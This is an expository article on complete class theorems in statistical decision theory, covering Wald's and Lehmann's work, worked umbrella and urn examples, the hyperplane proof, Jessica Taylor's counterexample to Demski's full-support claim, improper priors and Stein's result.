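# Complete class theorems and Abram Demski's use of them in agent foundations

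## What a complete class of decision rules is

Complete class theorems are results in the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. Suppose that no available alternative to a decision rule does better in some circumstances without doing worse in others. Then, under conditions that vary by theorem, some assignment of probabilities to those circumstances makes the rule the best available on average.

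Complete class theorems are attractive because they rest on about as weak a demand as one can make of a sensible person, which is not to use a rule when another rule beats it. Anyone who meets this demand acts as if they had a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible circumstances that they held before seeing any evidence, even if they have never thought about probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald proved the first general theorems of this kind in the 1940s. He did not want to assume that statisticians have priors.

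Abram Demski later used the theorems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what idealised agents are and how they reason. His essay *Complete Class* (2018), published on the forum LessWrong, argues that they support expected utility theory better than the familiar arguments about people who accept bets that are certain to lose money. He wanted to find out which assumptions behind standard decision theory are weakest and what happens without them. He considered only problems with finitely many states and observations, where the mathematics is simplest.

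### The parts of a decision problem

Someone about to leave the house has to decide whether to take an umbrella. They have a forecast, but it isn't very reliable.

A *state* is one complete way the relevant facts could be, and the person choosing does not know which state is the actual one. Here the two states are that it will rain and that it will stay dry. The *observation* is the forecast, which is either "rain" or "dry". A *likelihood* is the probability of an observation given a state. Suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time in either state, so the probability of a "rain" forecast is 0.8 if it will rain and 0.2 if it will stay dry. The *actions* are to carry the umbrella or to leave it at home.

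*Loss* is a number for how bad an action is in a given state. Suppose carrying the umbrella has a loss of 2 in any weather, because it is a nuisance, and leaving it has a loss of 10 in the rain and 0 on a dry day. Economists and philosophers more often use *utility*, a number for how good an action is in a given state. Changing the sign of a loss gives a utility. According to the MIT lecture notes *Decision Theory* (2003), statisticians often give the correct decision a loss of zero in every state, so that loss measures how much worse a decision is than the correct one, while a utility can also record that some states are more pleasant than others. Subtracting 2 from both losses in the rain state would make the umbrella problem fit the statisticians' convention without changing any comparison between rules.

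A *decision rule*, or policy, is a function from what the person observes to what they do. With two possible forecasts and two possible actions, there are four such rules. A *randomised rule* assigns a probability to each action for each observation, and the person picks an action at random with those probabilities, for example by tossing a coin or rolling a die. A rule without randomisation is the special case where every probability is 0 or 1.

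The *risk* of a rule is its expected loss in one fixed state, averaged over the observations and over the rule's own randomisation. In symbols, for a state θ and a rule δ,

R(θ, δ) = Σₓ F(x | θ) · L(θ, δ(x)),

where F(x | θ) is the likelihood of observation x and L is the loss. (For a randomised rule, L is itself an average over the actions.) Take the rule of carrying the umbrella only when the forecast predicts rain. On a wet day the forecast is right with probability 0.8, which costs 2, and wrong with probability 0.2, which costs 10, so the risk is 1.6 + 2 = 3.6. On a dry day the person carries the umbrella needlessly one time in five, and the risk is 0.4.

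| Rule | Risk if it rains | Risk if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 2 | 2 |
| Never carry | 10 | 0 |
| Follow the forecast | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Defy the forecast | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Each rule has two numbers, one for each state, because the problem does not yet include a probability of rain. The likelihoods describe how reliable the forecast is in each state, but not how often it rains.

### Dominance, admissibility and priors

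One rule *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and strictly better in at least one. Following the forecast dominates defying it, since 3.6 is less than 8.4 and 0.4 is less than 1.6. Demski calls this a Pareto improvement, an economics term for a change that helps at least one person and harms no one. Here, states take the place of people.

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gives a less obvious case. A statistician has nine measurements from a normal distribution of known spread and has to decide whether its unknown mean is below zero. One rule uses the sign of the measurements' average, and another uses the sign of their median. A mistake counts only when the true mean is further from zero than some margin. Inside the margin the two rules have equal risk, and outside it the average has lower risk wherever the true mean is, so the statistician can reject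 the median rule without any opinion about the mean's likely value.

A rule is *admissible* if no available rule dominates it. Always carrying, never carrying and following the forecast are all admissible. Tossing a coin to choose between always and never carrying is not, because both of its risks, 6 and 1, are higher than those of following the forecast. When randomised rules are included, the admissible rules are those that always carry after a forecast of rain or never carry after a forecast of dry weather. An admissible rule can still be a bad choice, since never carrying an umbrella is admissible even in a very rainy city.

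The person needs something more to choose among the admissible rules, such as a prior. Let p be the probability of rain before the forecast comes in. A rule's expected risk is the average of its two risks, weighted by p for rain and 1 − p for no rain. A rule is *Bayes-optimal* for that prior if no available rule has a lower expected risk. The expected risk is 2 for always carrying, 0.4 + 3.2p for following the forecast, and 10p for never carrying. So always carrying is best when p is above one half, following the forecast is best when p is between 1/17 (about 6%) and one half, and never carrying is best when p is below 1/17. At exactly one half, always carrying and following the forecast tie, as does every random mixture of them. Defying the forecast is not best for any value of p.

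Waiting for the forecast and then updating gives the same answer. With a prior of 0.3, a forecast of rain raises the probability of rain to about 0.63, so leaving the umbrella behind has an expected loss of 6.3, against 2 for carrying it. A dry forecast lowers the probability to just under 0.1 and the expected loss of leaving the umbrella behind to just under 1. The person therefore carries the umbrella only when the forecast is rain, which is the rule of following the forecast.

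So in this problem, the admissible rules are exactly the ones that are Bayes-optimal for some prior. Nearly the same is true of any problem with finitely many states and actions. The proof that every admissible rule in such a problem is Bayes-optimal for some prior works by fitting a line, or a hyperplane in higher dimensions, between two sets of points.

### Complete, essentially complete and minimal complete

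A set of rules is a *complete class* if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. Someone choosing a rule therefore loses nothing by considering only those in the class.

The definition requires nothing of the rules in the class. As Demski notes, the set of all rules is trivially complete, because no rule lies outside it. Completeness becomes informative when the class is small. Demski adds that the notion is a little silly in the finite case, where one can describe the admissible rules directly.

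Every complete class contains all the admissible rules, which limits how small it can be. If an admissible rule were outside the class, some rule inside would have to dominate it, and no rule dominates an admissible rule. For example, suppose the four rules in the table are the only ones available, without randomisation. The set of always carrying, never carrying and following the forecast is complete, because a rule in the set dominates the fourth rule. If following the forecast is also removed, the set is no longer complete, because neither remaining rule dominates it.

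An *essentially complete class* meets a slightly weaker condition. For every rule outside the class, some rule inside it does at least as well in every state, but it need not do better in any. Suppose the person owns a black umbrella and a blue one, equally heavy and waterproof. Always carrying the black one has the same risks as always carrying the blue one, so neither rule dominates the other. A complete class has to keep both rules, but an essentially complete class can drop one.

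A *minimal complete class* is a complete class that contains no smaller complete class. If one exists, it is exactly the set of admissible rules. Wald's short proof runs roughly as follows. The class contains every admissible rule, for the reason above. Suppose it also contained an inadmissible rule d. Some rule dominates d, and either that rule or a still better one is in the class, so the class has a member e that dominates d. Since e also dominates everything that d dominates, removing d would leave a smaller complete class, which contradicts minimality.

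The words "if such a class exists" are needed because some problems have no minimal complete class. In an exercise in *Decision Theory*, a person names any positive number a and suffers a loss of 1/a. A larger number would always have been better, so no choice is admissible. Any set of positive numbers without an upper bound is a complete class, such as the positive whole numbers or the powers of ten. None of these classes is minimal, because removing one member always leaves a complete class. Wald noted such exceptions, where losses approach a limit that no decision attains, but held that the admissible rules form a complete class under very general conditions.

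### Wald's programme and the origin of the term

Wald (1902–1950) worked in Austria and later in the United States. Schneeweiss, in *Abraham Wald*, names statistical decision theory as one of the two subjects that made him famous. By Wald's account, statistical theory before about 1940 dealt almost entirely with testing hypotheses and estimating quantities from observations planned in advance. His 1939 paper put both tasks into one framework that allowed any set of possible decisions. It introduced the risk function and the loss function, which he called a weight function. A 1945 paper connected the framework with John von Neumann's theory of games, with Nature choosing the state and the statistician choosing the rule. By his 1950 book, a rule also specified which observations to make and when to stop, and the risk included the cost of the observations.

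All this left the question of which rule to use. Comparing risks gives only a partial ranking, as with the umbrella, where always carrying is better on wet days and following the forecast is better on dry ones. A known prior would settle the matter. But in many statistical problems, Wald wrote, one cannot postulate that a prior exists, and where one does exist the experimenter usually does not know it. He thought it reasonable in such cases to use a *minimax* rule, one whose highest risk in any state is as low as possible. (For the umbrella that means always carrying it.)

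A complete class theorem lets the statistician discard most rules without adopting a prior or a worst-case attitude. Wald showed that, under fairly weak conditions, the rules that are Bayes-optimal for some prior form a complete class, and he gave this as his main reason for discussing them. The priors serve only to generate the class, so the statistician doesn't have to believe any of them.

One of his examples shows how much the list can shrink. A statistician has a fixed number of observations and knows that they come from one of two distributions. Choosing the wrong distribution incurs a loss of 1. A rule can divide the possible samples between the two answers in any way, so the number of rules is enormous. Under every Bayes-optimal rule, the statistician divides the sample's probability under the second distribution by its probability under the first, then chooses the second if the ratio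 is above some cutoff and the first if it is below. Ties can be broken by any chance method. These rules, taken over all cutoffs, are a complete class. Apart from how to break ties, the statistician only has to choose the cutoff. A Bayesian calculates it from the prior, and someone who distrusts priors can set it by how often they are willing to make one of the two possible mistakes.

Erich Lehmann came up with the idea of looking for such a class while he was a graduate student at Berkeley. Lehmann (1947), in *On Families of Admissible Tests*, considered hypotheses of a simple kind and found a family of tests for each. For any test, the family contains one with at least as much power everywhere, where power is the chance of rejecting the hypothesis when it is false. No test in the family has at least as much power everywhere as another in the family. Strictly, these two properties describe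 a minimal essentially complete class, although Bickel and Doksum (2022), in *Erich L. Lehmann*, follow the usual practice and credit him with the minimal complete class.

The paper nearly went unpublished. Lehmann recalled in *A Conversation with Erich L. Lehmann* (DeGroot, 1986) that his teacher Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of modern statistics, told him it was junk. He submitted it anyway, and Wald seized on it and made complete classes one of the two fundamental concepts of his theory, alongside minimax. Lehmann said he had set out the concept explicitly but "without the terminology", and without any inkling of a general decision theory or a connection with priors.

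Wald made that connection within the year, in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947). He showed that, under weak conditions, for any procedure that is not Bayes-optimal for some prior, there is one that is and whose risk is no higher in any possible state of the world. The title of that December 1947 note contains the phrase missing from Lehmann's paper, so Wald most likely coined the name, even though his 1950 book credits Lehmann with the concept.

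## Two states and a few actions: the theorem proved in the finite case

Demski illustrates the theorem with a choice between three actions when there are two possible states and nothing to observe. Each action is a pair of numbers, its utility in state 1 followed by its utility in state 2. The actions are (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1).

Neither of the other two actions dominates (2, 2), because each is worse in one of the states. A cautious person might even prefer (2, 2), since its worst outcome is 2 and the worst outcome of each of the others is 1. But a Bayesian never takes it, because no prior makes it optimal. Let p be the probability of state 1. The expected utility of (1, 10) is 10 − 9p, that of (10, 1) is 1 + 9p, and that of (2, 2) is always 2. For (2, 2) to do at least as well as (1, 10), p must be at least 8/9, but to do at least as well as (10, 1), p must be at most 1/9, and p can't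 be both.

If these three actions were the only options, the theorem would be false, because (2, 2) would be admissible without being optimal for any prior. Randomising removes the problem. Someone who tosses a fair coin between (1, 10) and (10, 1) has an expected utility of 5.5 in each state, and (5.5, 5.5) dominates (2, 2). Any mixture of the two that gives (1, 10) a probability between 1/9 and 8/9 also dominates (2, 2).

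The person who tosses the coin may still end up with a utility of 1, when (2, 2) would have guaranteed 2. The comparison therefore assumes that an even chance of 1 or 10 is as good as a certain 5.5. This assumption is standard in utility theory, but Demski later tries to derive it from weaker ones.

It also matters what the person switches to. The action (1, 10) is admissible and (2, 2) is not, but (1, 10) does not dominate (2, 2), and someone who is fairly sure of state 1 would expect to lose by switching to it. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, warns statisticians that knowing one rule is inadmissible and another is admissible is not enough to justify replacing the first with the second.

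The prior that supports the coin toss can be found on a graph with utility in state 1 on the horizontal axis and utility in state 2 on the vertical axis. The mixtures of (1, 10) and (10, 1) form the straight line between those two points, where the two utilities add up to 11, and no available option lies above that line. For a fixed prior, points with equal expected utility also lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on p. The two lines have the same slope when p is one half. Every mixture then has an expected utility of 5.5, and no option has more. Under any other prior, one end of the line is better than all the points between, so one half is the only prior that makes those points optimal. The end (1, 10) is optimal for every p up to one half, and (10, 1) for every p from one half upwards.

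### The proof

The general proof works the same way, with one dimension for each state. It is easier to write in terms of risk, so lower numbers are now better. If there are k states, a rule's risk vector lists its risk in each state and is a point in k-dimensional space. The *risk set* contains the risk vectors of all the available rules.

The risk set is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The person can reach any point on the segment between two rules' risk vectors by using one rule with probability λ and the other with probability 1 − λ. In every state, the mixture's risk is the average of the two rules' risks with those weights.

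This mixture draws a whole rule at random before the observation, whereas a randomised rule, as defined earlier, picks an action at random after it. The University of Washington lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* show that the two methods are equivalent in the finite case. Suppose someone carries an umbrella with probability 0.9 after a forecast of rain and 0.3 after a dry forecast. They could instead draw one of four rules before the forecast, with probability 0.27 for always carrying, 0.07 for never carrying, 0.63 for following the forecast and 0.03 for defying it. Each rule's probability is the product of the probabilities of its two actions, one for each forecast.

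Let r be the risk vector of an admissible rule, and let Q be the set of all vectors that are no higher than r in any state and lower in at least one, whether or not any rule achieves them. With two states, Q is the quarter of the plane below and to the left of r, including the edges but not r itself. Q is convex, because any weighted average of two vectors that improve on r also improves on r. Q shares no point with the risk set, because a rule with a risk vector in Q would dominate the admissible rule.

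The proof then uses the *separating hyperplane theorem*, a standard result in geometry. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and in general the set of points at which some weighted sum of the coordinates equals a constant. By the theorem, whenever two convex sets in a finite-dimensional space have no point in common, some hyperplane has one set on each side of it, though either set may touch it. So there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, not all zero, and a constant c such that

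w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ ≤ c ≤ w₁t₁ + … + wₖtₖ

for every vector s in Q and every vector t in the risk set. The list of weights is the hyperplane's normal vector, which points at a right angle to it.

None of the weights is negative. If w₁ were negative, lowering a vector's first entry would raise the left-hand sum, and Q contains vectors whose first entry is low enough to push that sum past c. So every weight is zero or positive, and at least one is positive. Dividing the weights and c by the total of the weights leaves the hyperplane unchanged and makes the weights add up to one. With one weight for each state, they now form a prior.

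We still need to show that the admissible rule is optimal for this prior. Since r is in the risk set, its weighted sum is at least c. Q contains vectors arbitrarily close to r, and their sums are all at most c, so the sum for r is also at most c. It therefore equals c, and no point in the risk set has a lower sum. With the prior as weights, this sum is a rule's expected risk, so the admissible rule is Bayes-optimal.

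This argument needs finitely many states and the freedom to randomise. It makes no use of the number of actions or observations. (With infinitely many states, statisticians have to replace some of the priors with limits of priors or with weights that have no finite total.)

The converse has a shorter proof. Suppose a rule is Bayes-optimal for a full-support prior, but another rule dominates it. The other rule has lower risk in at least one state, and no higher risk in the rest. Because the prior gives every state positive probability, the other rule also has lower expected risk, which contradicts the optimality of the original rule. The proof fails if the prior gives zero probability to the only state where the other rule is better, because an improvement there does not change the expected risk.

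Suppose there are finitely many states, actions and observations. The risk set then consists of all weighted averages of finitely many points, one for each deterministic rule, so it is closed and bounded. Take any inadmissible rule. Among the rules that do at least as well as it in every state, choose one whose risks have the smallest total, which exists because the risk set is closed and bounded. This rule dominates the inadmissible one, and it is admissible, since any rule that dominated it would be in the same group with a smaller total. Each inadmissible rule is therefore dominated by an admissible one, so the admissible rules are a complete class. Every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior, so the Bayes-optimal rules are a complete class too.

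### Adding observations

Suppose a prize is in box A or box B, and a hint names the correct box 80% of the time. Choosing the wrong box has a loss of 1. There are four deterministic rules. Always choosing A has risk 0 if the prize is in A and 1 if it is in B, so its risk vector is (0, 1). Always choosing B has (1, 0), following the hint has (0.2, 0.2), and doing the opposite has (0.8, 0.8).

On a graph, the risk set is a four-sided figure with these points as its corners. As in the umbrella example, every deterministic rule except doing the opposite is admissible, and so are the points on the two edges that meet at (0.2, 0.2). Every other point in the figure is inadmissible, including (0.5, 0.5), the risk of tossing a coin to choose a box.

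Let p be the prior probability that the prize is in A. The expected risk is 1 − p for always choosing A, p for always choosing B, and 0.2 for following the hint whatever p is. Following the hint is therefore optimal when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Above 0.8 the person should choose A even if the hint names B, and below 0.2 they should choose B even if the hint names A.

A range of priors supports the rule at the corner (0.2, 0.2) because a straight line can touch the figure there at many angles without cutting into it. At a point partway along an edge, only the line containing that edge can do this. The edge from (0.2, 0.2) to (0, 1) corresponds to a prior of 0.8 for A. Along this edge, the person chooses A when the hint names A and randomises when it names B. A hint of B lowers the probability of A from 0.8 to one half, so the two choices are then equally good.

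With more possible observations, the figure has more corners. In an example from *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, someone draws a ball from one of two urns and guesses which urn it came from. Urn 1 has 10 red balls, 20 blue and 70 green, while urn 2 has 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Guessing urn 2 when the ball came from urn 1 has a loss of 10, and the opposite mistake has a loss of 6. With three colours and two guesses, there are eight deterministic rules, of which four are admissible.

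| Guess urn 2 after | Risk if it is urn 1 | Risk if it is urn 2 | Optimal when the prior probability of urn 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any colour | 10 | 0 | at most 0.15 |
| Red or blue | 3 | 1.2 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| Red only | 1 | 3.6 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| No colour | 0 | 6 | at least 0.71 |

A red ball is four times as likely to come from urn 2 as from urn 1, a blue ball twice as likely, and a green ball less than a third as likely. The four rules in the table are therefore cutoff rules, like those in Wald's example with two distributions. Guessing urn 2 after blue but not after red is not a cutoff rule, because red favours urn 2 more than blue does. Its risks are 2 and 3.6, so guessing urn 2 only after red dominates it.

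The minimax rule in this example is a mixture. The person guesses urn 1 after a green ball, urn 2 after a red ball, and urn 1 with probability 9/22 after a blue ball. The risk is about 2.18 for either urn, and no rule has a lower maximum. Someone could arrive at this rule by thinking only about the worst case, but it is also Bayes-optimal for a prior probability of 6/11 for urn 1. With that prior, the two guesses are equally good after a blue ball.

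### Priors that rule out a state

The two halves of the proof place different conditions on the prior. An admissible rule is optimal for some prior, but the proof allows that prior to give some states zero probability. A Bayes-optimal rule is certain to be admissible only if its prior has full support. In his original theorem, Demski removed this difference by claiming that a rule is admissible if and only if it is optimal for some full-support prior.

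Jessica Taylor objected in the comments on Demski's post with an example in which someone forecasts the probability q that a coin will land heads. The loss is the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. A forecast of 0 has no loss if the coin lands tails. Every other forecast has some loss in that state, as does any random mixture that includes one. So no rule dominates the forecast of 0, which makes it admissible.

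If a person's prior probability of heads is h, the expected loss from forecasting q is h(1 − q)² + (1 − h)q², which is lowest when q equals h. A forecast of 0 is therefore optimal only for someone who is certain of tails. For someone who thinks heads has one chance in a hundred, moving the forecast from 0 to 0.01 lowers the expected loss, because it adds only 0.0001 to the loss if the coin lands tails and subtracts 0.0199 if it lands heads. If the probability of heads is smaller but nonzero, a smaller move still lowers the expected loss.

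Taylor also found the step where the proof fails. She asked whether the hyperplane could be parallel to one of the axes, and in her example it has to be. If the horizontal axis is the loss when the coin lands tails, the possible forecasts form a curve that leaves (0, 1) heading straight down. The only line that touches the risk set there without cutting into it is vertical, and a vertical line corresponds to a prior with no weight on heads. Demski agreed, replying that the separating hyperplane theorem gives only "less than or equal to" and that he had been assuming "less than".

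He then edited the theorem so that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for *some* prior. This made the "only if" half true but the "if" half false. For example, an action with utilities (1, 1) dominates one with utilities (1, 0), but both have an expected utility of 1 under a prior that is certain of state 1, so the dominated action is Bayes-optimal for that prior. The post's proof covers just the "only if" half.

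A prior that rules out a state can still lead to an admissible rule. If only one rule is optimal under the prior, that rule is admissible, because any rule that dominated it would also be optimal. The forecast of 0 is an example. An inadmissible rule can be optimal only when it ties with another, as with (1, 1) and (1, 0), where the person is indifferent under the prior between a good action and a worse one.

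The same gap is known in economics. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies groups of people, with a weight for each person in place of a probability for each state, and assumes that the set of achievable utilities is closed and convex. In terms of states, every rule that is optimal for a full-support prior is admissible, and every admissible rule is optimal for some prior, but neither converse holds in general.

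Their exact condition for admissibility uses a finite sequence of priors. The person finds the options that are optimal for the first prior, then picks the best of those according to the second, and so on. Earlier priors may assign zero probability to some states, but the last must have full support. An option is admissible if and only if it remains after some such sequence, which never needs more priors than states. The forecast of 0 is admissible because it is the only optimal option under a prior certain of tails. The action (1, 0) is optimal under a prior certain of state 1, but so is (1, 1), which is better under any full-support prior.

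Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that every admissible point of a closed convex set is a limit of points that are each optimal for some full-support prior. For example, the forecasts 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on are each optimal for such a prior, and they approach 0. However, with three or more states, the limit of such a sequence may be inadmissible. In an example that Che and colleagues adapt from the 1953 paper, such a sequence approaches the utilities (0, 1, 0), even though (0, 1, 1) is available and dominates them.

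### When the full-support version is true

After Taylor's comment, Demski thought his original theorem might still hold with finitely many actions, because he could not see how to build an example like hers without infinitely many forecasts. He had no proof, and he felt that a claim which fails for infinite sets of actions was "wrong in spirit" anyway.

The original theorem is that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some full-support prior. This is true if states, actions and observations are all finite and the person can randomise.

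The boxes show why. Always choosing A has risk (0, 1), where a vertical line touches the risk set. This line corresponds to certainty that the prize is in A. But the edge from (0, 1) to (0.2, 0.2) is not vertical, so the line can tilt toward it without cutting into the set. Any prior that gives A a probability of at least 0.8 but less than 1 has full support and makes always choosing A optimal. In Taylor's example the boundary is a curve that starts out vertical, so any such tilt would cut into the set.

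In more dimensions, the argument starts from the 1953 result that every admissible point is a limit of points that are optimal for full-support priors. When everything is finite, the risk set is a *polytope*, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. The optimal points for a given prior form a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge, a side and so on. A polytope has only finitely many faces, and each contains its own boundary, so a limit of points on faces that are optimal for full-support priors must also lie on one of those faces. Every admissible point is therefore optimal for a full-support prior. Che and colleagues give this argument for groups of people.

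Rougier makes the same mistake as Demski in his 2015 notes. He proves the full-support theorem with everything finite, so his conclusion is correct. But he takes any hyperplane that touches the risk set at an admissible point and asserts that all its weights are positive, because lowering any entry of the risk vector would leave the risk set. Always choosing A has the risk vector (0, 1), and lowering either entry does leave the risk set. Yet the vertical line touches the risk set at that point with a weight of zero on B. A hyperplane with positive weights exists, but Rougier needed to choose it rather than take any hyperplane that touches the set.

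Other lecture notes drop some of the conditions. Rougier's *Statistical Decision Theory* (2017) states the full-support theorem for any problem with finitely many states. Shaw's *Statistical Inference* (2019) requires finitely many states and observations but puts no limit on the actions. Taylor's example has two states and no observations, so it refutes both versions.

The theorem also fails when there are infinitely many possible observations, even with two states and two actions. Suppose a measurement comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and a wrong guess about the state has a loss of 1. Always guessing state 1 has risk (0, 1). To lower the risk in state 2, a person has to guess state 2 for some range of measurements. Every range also has positive probability in state 1, so the risk in state 1 would rise above 0. Always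 guessing state 1 is therefore admissible.

Now suppose the person's prior probability of state 1 is p, which is less than 1. A measurement x is e^(x − 1/2) times as likely in state 2 as in state 1. The person does best to guess state 2 when this ratio is greater than p/(1 − p), or equivalently when x is greater than 1/2 + ln(p/(1 − p)). With p at 0.999, the cutoff is about 7.4. A measurement that high is extremely rare in either state, but it is possible. Every p below 1 has such a cutoff, so always guessing state 1 is optimal only for someone certain of state 1.

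Whether a full-support prior can make always choosing A optimal depends on how strong the evidence for B can get. One hint about the boxes can multiply the odds of B against A by at most four. With n independent hints the limit is 4ⁿ, so always choosing A is optimal for any prior on A of at least 4ⁿ/(4ⁿ + 1). That is 0.8 for one hint, about 0.94 for two and about 0.999999 for ten. This threshold gets closer to 1 with every hint but never reaches it, so there is always a full-support prior that works. A normally distributed measurement can favor B by an arbitrarily large factor, so always choosing A is then optimal only if the prior on A is 1.

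Demski's guess is therefore right in the setting of his post, since the post considers only finite sets of states and observations and the theorem assumes finitely many actions. But it is wrong for the theorem as worded, which requires only the states and actions to be finite.

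## Estimating a normal mean: what changes with infinitely many states

The hyperplane proof needs finitely many states, but many ordinary problems have infinitely many. When someone weighs a parcel, its true weight could be any number in some range, and each number is a state. In such problems, an admissible rule may have no prior that makes it optimal, and the admissible rules may not form a complete class.

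### How the finite proof breaks down

*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives an example that amounts to estimating a coin's unknown probability of heads, b, from one toss. Here b can be any number above 0 and up to 1, and the loss is the squared error. Always answering 0 has risk b². Any rule that gives another answer after heads or after tails has a higher risk than that when b is close enough to 0, so no rule dominates always answering 0.

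Yet no prior makes this rule optimal. Every possible value of b is above 0, so its average is above 0 under any prior, whatever the toss shows. A slightly higher answer therefore has a lower expected loss. A prior with nearly all its weight close to 0 comes close to justifying the rule's answer, and moving that weight even closer to 0 narrows the gap. But only a prior that puts all its weight on 0 would fully justify the answer, and 0 is not a possible value of b.

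Completeness can fail for a different reason. The finite proof relies on a closed risk set, but in other problems the points of the risk set can approach a limit outside it. (Only limits on the lower edge matter, and Hult, in *Lecture Notes*, calls a risk set that contains them "closed from below".)

This can happen even with two states. *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a forecaster states a probability p that an event will happen and 1 − p that it won't. The loss for each number is its squared error, plus a penalty of 0.5 if the number is on the wrong side of one half. When p is exactly one half, only one of the two penalties applies, and the risk is 1 in each state. When p is just above one half, the risk is close to 0.5 if the event happens and close to 1.5 if it doesn't.

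The forecaster can get as close as they like to the risks (0.75, 1.25) by tossing a coin between these two forecasts, but can't reach them. Every rule that falls just short of those risks is inadmissible, because a rule that gets slightly closer dominates it. No admissible rule dominates any of these rules, so the admissible rules are not a complete class.

### One reading: an admissible rule without a prior

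Now suppose a scale gives a reading x that is normally distributed around the true value θ with a standard deviation of 1, and θ can be any real number. The person sees one reading and estimates θ, again with squared error as the loss. The obvious estimate is x, which has a risk of 1 whatever θ is.

For someone whose prior for θ is normal, with mean 0 and variance t, the best estimate under squared error is the average value of θ given the reading, which is x·t/(t + 1). The estimate is closer to 0 than x is, unless x = 0. Its risk is (t² + θ²)/(t + 1)², which is below 1 when θ² is less than 2t + 1.

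| Prior variance t | Estimate | Risk when θ = 0 | Lower risk than x when θ is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5x | 0.25 | −1.7 and 1.7 |
| 9 | 0.9x | 0.81 | −4.4 and 4.4 |
| 99 | 0.99x | 0.980 | −14.1 and 14.1 |
| 999 | 0.999x | 0.998 | −44.7 and 44.7 |

As t grows, these estimates approach x, so x is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules, but it isn't Bayes-optimal for any prior. Let m(x) be the probability density of the reading, averaged over the prior, and let m′ be its slope. The average value of θ given the reading is x + m′(x)/m(x). This equals x at every reading only if m′ is zero everywhere, which would make m constant along the whole infinite line. No probability density can be constant there, because the total area under it must be 1.

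The estimate x is nevertheless admissible. Suppose some rule dominated it. Risk varies continuously with θ, so the rule's risk would be below 1 by some margin over an interval. Say the margin is 0.01 for every θ between −0.5 and 0.5. A normal prior with variance t = 1,000,000 gives that interval a probability of about 0.0004, so the rule's expected risk would be below 1 by at least 0.000004. However, the lowest possible expected risk under this prior is t/(t + 1), which is below 1 by only about 0.000001. The rule's expected risk would be lower than the lowest possible, so no such rule exists.

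This argument, called Blyth's method, works for any margin and any interval if t is large enough. As t grows, the probability of the interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, while the room for improvement shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/t.

### Improper priors

As their variance grows, the normal priors in this argument don't approach any prior, because the probability of every bounded interval falls to zero. With a variance of 10,000, the probability that θ is between −1 and 1 is already below 1%. Rescaling each density to equal 1 at 0 makes the densities approach a constant, but the area under them grows without limit.

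An *improper prior* assigns states weights whose total is infinite, whereas the weights of an ordinary, or *proper*, prior total 1. The flat improper prior gives every interval a weight equal to its length. Updating it on a reading x in the usual way gives a proper distribution for θ, normal with mean x and variance 1. A *generalised Bayes rule* chooses the action with the lowest expected loss after such an update. Under the flat prior, it estimates θ as x. Duanmu and Roy credit the term "generalised Bayes" to Sacks, who asked whether every limit of Bayes-optimal estimates comes from a generalised Bayes rule.

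With finitely many states, a rule that is optimal for a full-support prior is admissible, but the argument for this fails for the flat prior. The estimator x has risk 1 in every state, so its total risk over the flat prior is infinite. A rule that dominated x could also have infinite total risk, so comparing the totals would not rule it out.

Flat weights also lead to strange beliefs. Suppose someone treats all positive whole numbers as equally likely for each of two unknown numbers. Once they learn the first number, they are certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger. If they learn the second number instead, they are certain that the first is larger. Statisticians call this *nonconglomerability*, meaning that an event's probability before learning a quantity can differ from its probability given every possible value of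 that quantity. Duanmu and Roy count it among the drawbacks of abandoning ordinary priors.

### Three or more readings: Stein's result

Now suppose there are d unknown values, which can be unrelated, with one reading of each, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Reporting every reading unchanged has a risk of d and is still the generalised Bayes rule for the flat prior.

Charles Stein showed in 1956 that this rule is inadmissible when d is three or more. In 1961 Willard James and Stein published a simple rule that dominates it:

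δ(x) = (1 − (d − 2)/|x|²) · x,

where x is now the list of readings and |x|² is the sum of their squares. The rule multiplies every reading by the same factor, which depends on all of them. Its risk is

d − (d − 2)² · E[1/|x|²],

where E is the average over possible readings in a given state. The subtracted term is always positive, so the risk is below d in every state. When all the true values are 0, the average of 1/|x|² is 1/(d − 2), and the risk is 2. So in ten dimensions the James–Stein rule has a risk of 2 at the origin, against 10 for the unchanged readings. If all ten true values are 1, its risk is below 6.5, and if they are all 10, it is about 9.94. The saving keeps shrinking as the true values move away from 0, but never disappears.

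The James–Stein estimate lowers the expected total loss, but for a single one of the ten quantities it can have a higher risk than the reading. If only that quantity matters, no rule dominates the reading. So the result is a reason to change rules only for someone who cares about the sum of the errors.

The James–Stein rule is also inadmissible. When |x|² is less than d − 2, it multiplies the readings by a negative number, and replacing that number with zero gives a rule that dominates it. But William Strawderman showed in 1971 that with five or more quantities, some rules that dominate the unchanged readings are Bayes-optimal for proper priors.

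The number of dimensions, d, matters because it affects how the two rates in Blyth's method compare. Under normal priors with variance t, the room for improvement on x is d/(t + 1), while the probability of a small region shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(d/2). With three or more dimensions, the probability shrinks faster than the room for improvement, so the contradiction no longer arises. With two, both shrink in proportion to 1/t. Duanmu and Roy claim in their preprint that the normal priors prove admissibility in that case too, but the proof requires the ratio of the room for improvement to the probability to fall to zero, and it doesn't. Their conclusion is still correct, since it can be proved with other priors.

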